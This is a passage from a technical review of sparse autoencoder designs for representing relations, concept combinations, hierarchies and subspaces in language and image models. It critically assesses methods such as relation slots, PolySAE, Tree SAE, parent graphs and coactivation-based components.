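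$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\perp} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$$

The alignment term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ rewards the relevant relation's slot for being stronger than the other slots. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\perp}$ penalises correlation between the slots and the ordinary latents, so that the relation isn't also stored there. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ trains a small extra network to predict the answer from the slots alone.

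In layer 6, the correct slot was the strongest on every test question, and on 91% of questions worded in ways absent from training. In layer 0, it was the strongest on 24% of test questions. To test whether the slots could control the model's answers, the researchers asked GPT-2 about one relation and added the direction of another relation's slot to its activations. At strength 2, the model gave the person's correct answer for the substituted relation in 84.7% of cases, although the paper's abstract gives 94.8%. For example, it answered a question about a birth date with the name of the person's university. The success rate was 54% at strength 1 and 23% at strength 10.

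The correlation penalty was essential for control. Without it, the slots still identified the relation in 69% of reworded questions, but swaps worked less than 5% of the time. The ordinary latents presumably still encoded the relation, so changing the slot alone had little effect.

A slot shows which relation the question is about, but it doesn't link a person to a fact. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of training schedules, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$, the term they present as a guarantee that the slots predict the answer itself, ended at about 3.4. That is as much uncertainty as a choice among 30 equally likely answers, so the slots narrow down the answer without containing it.

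They also tested two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", using 20 relations and 60 people. GPT-2 wrote the mentor's name and then the classmate's. The "mentor" slot was always the strongest at the first name and the "classmate" slot at the second. Swaps succeeded about four times as often as with an ordinary SAE, and more often than with a linear probe, although the probe classified the relations almost perfectly. If the question were about the mentor of Barbara's classmate, the same two slots would fire in the opposite order. The slots don't encode which step comes first, so a reader has to get the order from the tokens.

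### Concepts defined in advance

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, went further and fixed in advance which entries of the whole sparse code could be nonzero. They wrote about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 from a list of concepts, such as "blond hair", "blue eyes", "on horseback" and "holding a gun". Each concept had its own block of ten numbers, which were zero in every prompt without that concept. Training adjusted these numbers and a decoder to reconstruct the generator's encoding of each prompt. It used no encoder or sparsity penalty and took about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

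For a prompt with the set of concepts $S$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k \in S} W_k\, \sigma(y_k)$$

where $y_k$ is the block for concept $k$ and $W_k$ is the matching part of the decoder. Because $y_k$ is the same in every prompt, each term is a single fixed vector. The model is therefore a plain sum with one vector per concept, which an ordinary regression on the list of concepts could fit just as well. The blocks of ten numbers add nothing to it.

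The researchers left some combinations out of training, such as a blonde girl with blue eyes in certain scenes. They took the code for a brunette with blue eyes, replaced the "brunette" block with the "blond" block, and generated pictures from the edited code. In more than 50 pictures they checked by eye, the hair colour always changed correctly. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that other parts of the picture sometimes changed too.

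This is decent evidence that the concepts recombine, but each picture showed only one person. If a picture showed a blonde girl and a brunette, one in a hat and the other in a cap, the sum of the concepts would be the same whichever girl wore the hat. Zhang and McCoy's filler-role SAE avoids this problem for nouns because it has separate latents for a noun as subject and as object.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses a probe with roles and fillers to read a 64-square board from a network's activations. Each square is empty or holds one of two players' pieces, so a list of separate directions would need 192 entries, one for each square and content. The probe instead learns 64 vectors for squares, three for contents, and a shared map from the activations to a table. Multiplying the table by a square's vector and a content's vector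 shows whether that square has that content. A flat dictionary leaves out this kind of rule, but the probe learns it from labelled boards and a fixed set of roles.

### Letting latents interact

An ordinary SAE must either give "Starbucks" its own latent or represent it as the sum of "star" and "coffee". Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, kept the usual encoder and gave the decoder extra vectors for pairs and triples of latents:

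$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, p_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k\, q_{ijk}$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. The vector $p_{ij}$ appears only when latents $i$ and $j$ are both active, and $q_{ijk}$ appears only when latents $i$, $j$ and $k$ are all active.

Their 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a vector for each. PolySAE instead gives each latent a short list of numbers $u_i$, typically 64, and computes

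$$p_{ij} = C\,(u_i * u_j)$$

where $*$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and the matrix $C$ is the same for every pair. The pair vectors then all lie in a 64-dimensional part of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space, and the decoder's extra terms add only about 3% to the SAE's parameters.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three sparsity rules, and found that reconstruction was about equally good. They also picked the single latent that best identified each of several labelled categories, such as a text's language or news topic. PolySAE's latents had F1 scores about 8 points higher on average, but the gain was about 12 points on GPT-2 small and only 3 on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model. The higher scores suggest cleaner latents, but they don't measure how well PolySAE represents combinations of features.

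The evidence on combinations is weaker. The strength of a learned interaction was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how often its two latents occurred together. Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign that the interactions capture composition, but random weights would also have a correlation near zero. They then had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of the stronger interactions for how well each matched the concept its two latents would form together. About 12% scored above 0.9, which is impressive only if unrelated pairs would rarely score that high.

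They also steered GPT-2 towards 27 compound concepts, such as the Keystone pipeline by combining "Canada" and "oil". PolySAE's latents beat those of an ordinary SAE on 21 of them. The steering vector was the sum $d_i + d_j$, without the interaction vector $p_{ij}$, so the result shows that training with interactions gives better directions for individual latents, but doesn't test the interaction vectors themselves.

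The products also add no information to the code, because they depend only on the latents' strengths. If "star" and "coffee" fire equally strongly for the company and for a film star's coffee, the decoder adds the same Starbucks vector both times. The products don't record order either, since $z_i z_j$ equals $z_j z_i$. PolySAE produces the same pair vector whichever animal is on top if it has one latent for the duck and one for the capybara.

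Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks store the identity of features and their "integration", meaning how they combine, in the same activations. To capture both, Claflin added two components to a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model. One is linear in the latents. The other sums the products of all pairs, using the identity

$$\sum_{i<j} (v_i f_i) * (v_j f_j) = \tfrac12\Big[\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i f_i)^2\Big]$$

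where $f_i$ is a latent's strength, $v_i$ is a learned list of 300 numbers, and the squares apply entry by entry. The right-hand side makes it possible to include every pair without listing the pairs.

When Claflin trained all the parts together, the reconstruction error fell by 41% compared with an SAE alone, and the distortion of the model's predictions when it ran on the reconstructions fell by about 52%. Nearly all of the drop in distortion came from the linear component, which reduced it by 50.9% on its own. The products reduced it by 8.6% on their own, but adding them to the linear component gained only about one more percentage point.

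That fits poorly with the idea of a separate integration space. If the linear component receives the same active latents as the ordinary decoder, the two add up to a single linear decoder, which a plain SAE could have learned. The linear component's gain would then reflect how well Claflin trained the baseline rather than any interaction.

Claflin also looked directly for a meaningful interaction. A second SAE, trained on the pair component, had a latent whose response to a text depended on both the text's formality and its emotion. Clamping this latent changed the model's preference for words such as "devastated" and "whatever" in a way that formality and emotion did not explain separately (p = 0.027). The result is suggestive at best, because this is one latent out of 7,500, chosen because it responded most to these texts.

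*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the products in the encoder instead. The encoder computes two short lists, $p$ and $q$, and gives each latent the strength $\sqrt{p_i q_j}$ before the TopK step, so a latent can fire only if both $p_i$ and $q_j$ are active. Lists of 4 and 8 entries give 32 latents. Because the lists are separate, "duck" in the first and "capybara" in the second gives a different latent from the reverse, so this design could in principle represent order. But each ordered pair would still need its own latent and decoder direction, and training doesn't require the lists to correspond to roles.

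### Trees and graphs of latents

Hierarchical dictionaries represent relations that hold across texts, such as a duck being a bird, rather than relations specific to one text, such as a duck sitting on a capybara's back. A hierarchy can make a large dictionary easier to navigate and may reduce absorption, but it doesn't show what is happening in a particular sentence.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives each general latent, such as "dog", its own small autoencoder for special cases, such as breeds. This autoencoder runs only when the general latent is active. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule within one dictionary by setting a child latent to zero unless its parent is active.

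Cao and colleagues also show that firing together is a poor test of whether one latent is the parent of another. In one dictionary, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active whenever the political latent fired. They therefore also require both latents' directions to align with a linear probe for the child's concept. To encourage this alignment, they train the SAE to reconstruct the activation from the top level alone, then from the top two levels, and so on.

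In a tree, each latent has at most one parent. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, let a latent have any number of parents, including none. For each child, they compare sets of possible parents. All the parents in a set must usually be active when the child is, and their combined contribution must resemble the child's. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide. The resulting graph guides further training of the dictionary, and the process repeats until the graph and dictionary stabilize.

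On artificial data with 24 features, the method recovered every feature's parents, including both parents of the eight features that had two. An ordinary SAE also found all 24 features and reconstructed the data perfectly, so reconstruction quality indicates little about how features are organised. On Gemma 2 2B, about 23% of the dictionary's 30,720 latents had parents, and about 5% had more than one.

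One child latent fires on references to the appellant in a lawsuit. Its three parents respond to appellate phrases, to forms of "appeal", and to the parties in a case. All three are active at 91% of the places where the child fires, and the child fires at 99% of the places where all three are active. Together, the parents account for about 55% of the child's contribution, compared with 25% for the best single parent. The child is close to a logical "and" of its parents, but unlike the merged "red triangle" latent, it doesn't stop them from firing.

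Shen and colleagues sampled links from the graph and checked whether they held on new text, whether the child latent added anything beyond its parent, and whether a language model judged them sensible from the latents' labels. About 70% passed all three checks, compared with 41% for a graph built from an ordinary SAE after training and 19% for Tree SAE. The first two checks resemble the method's own criteria for choosing links, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

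*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) is a more independent test, though it covers only image models and leaves out Tree SAE and the graph method. It compares six kinds of SAE, most of which had hierarchies only two levels deep. An ordinary TopK SAE already had many sensible groups, while the design with a small autoencoder under each general latent did badly. Its parents and children fired together, as the architecture requires, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents.

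They also found partial absorption, in which a parent latent activates more weakly as its child activates more strongly. Checking only whether the parent fires would miss this. The hierarchies also inherit quirks of the underlying model. In CLIP, one latent for "pool" covers both swimming pools and billiards, which share a word but look very different.

### Blocks in place of single directions

Block dictionaries replace the single direction with a small subspace. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) writes the model as

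$$x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g + \varepsilon$$

where $D_g$ is a set of perpendicular directions for concept $g$, $z_g$ is a short list of numbers giving a position in that subspace, $S$ is the small set of active concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The encoder keeps the $k$ blocks in which the activation is longest. The sparsity limit applies to blocks, so all the numbers inside an active block can be nonzero. A circle of colours can then be one unit, while an ordinary SAE would need several latents to cover it.

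*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tests blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions on activations from the image model DINOv3. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that shrinks the dimensions a block doesn't need, and proves that under its assumptions a single block recovers a feature's whole subspace. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, reach a similar goal with latents that are quadratic in the activation. For example, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is constant around a circle, so one such latent can detect the whole circle. They found that autoencoders with different geometric assumptions learned different dictionary entries but recovered the same subspace, as with the unstable latents in GPT-2.

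Blocks might also suit binding IDs. If each text drew random IDs from a 20-dimensional space, one 20-dimensional block could replace the 40 or so latents that an ordinary SAE would need, and the ID would count toward sparsity no more than any other active concept. Two bound words would then have the same coordinates in that block, which a person could check by comparing them. This follows from arithmetic, not from an experiment.

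### Grouping the latents of a finished SAE

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used public SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B rather than training a new dictionary. They gave the model prompts such as "The capital city of China is", each preceded by a few worked examples. At each layer, they kept the latents that were among the five most active on any token. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After they removed latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, the remaining ones formed separate linked groups, which they call components.

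They found components for concepts, such as China, and for relations, such as "capital of". The China component was the same whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency. They tested the components by setting one to zero and amplifying another, using question wordings they had not used to find the components. On a question about the language of China, replacing the China component with the Nigeria component made the model answer "English", and replacing the language component with the capital component made it answer "Beijing".

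| Component replaced | Country facts | Translating words | Transforming verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The weak results for verbs are partly due to the relations tested. Steering towards a synonym, an antonym or a past tense never worked, while steering towards a word's first letter worked 81% of the time. Some components may also represent something other than what Deng and colleagues intended. When they steered the past tense of another verb towards "sink", the model sometimes wrote "sought" or "slid", which suggests that the "sink" component partly represented words starting with "s".

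Combining "Nigeria" with "language" doesn't require binding, because a bag with one country and one relation has only one reading. A prompt about the capital of China and the currency of Nigeria would be harder, since the same four components also fit the currency of China and the capital of Nigeria.

The grouping method is also unlikely to find a relation between two words. It links latents whose activations rise and fall together across tokens, so it mostly joins latents that fire on the same word in successive layers. In "Alice lives in Paris", it would never link a latent that fires only on "Alice" to one that fires only on "Paris", however closely the model connects them.

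### Costs, and relations that nobody listed

| Design | What researchers supply | What it adds | Main test of relations or combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation slots (Yang and colleagues) | Relations, with a label for every training question | One latent per relation and three loss terms | Swapping one listed relation for another |
| Supplied code (El Harzli and colleagues) | All concepts in every prompt | A block per concept, with no encoder | Hair colour in unseen combinations, judged by eye |
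| Interacting latents (Koromilas and colleagues) | Nothing about the concepts | About 3% more parameters | Steering towards 27 compound concepts |
| Identity and integration (Claflin) | Nothing about the concepts | A second network for linear and pair terms | One latent's effect on formal and emotional words |
| Graph of parents (Shen and colleagues) | Criteria for what counts as a parent | Repeated rounds of training and graph building | Whether parent links hold on new text |
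| Grouped latents (Deng and colleagues) | Prompts for each concept and relation | No training, but an SAE at every layer | Replacing a concept, a relation or both |

Labels make success easy to measure but limit what the dictionary can find. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the match between slots and relations comes from training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the relations. In a preliminary test, they extended the method to 91 relations from FB15K, a database of facts, but these too came from a list. Grouping needs no labels during training, but Deng and colleagues chose the relations when they wrote the prompts, and picked the components that changed the answers as expected. Grouping also depends on the quality of the latents. None of the components they found for Spain had a latent whose published description mentioned Spain.

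The interaction models and the parent graphs come closest to finding relations that their designers did not specify. But the interactions are symmetric, and a parent link always means "more general than". The reported tests of these designs therefore don't show whether they find unspecified relations about who did what to whom.

One could run a simple version of that test with AlignSAE by training slots for five of the six biographical relations and checking whether any ordinary latent comes to represent the sixth. The existing comparison isn't encouraging, because an ordinary SAE spread its activation for each relation over hundreds or thousands of latents. But that measure also counts latents that fire on every question, so it may hide a few latents specific to one relation.
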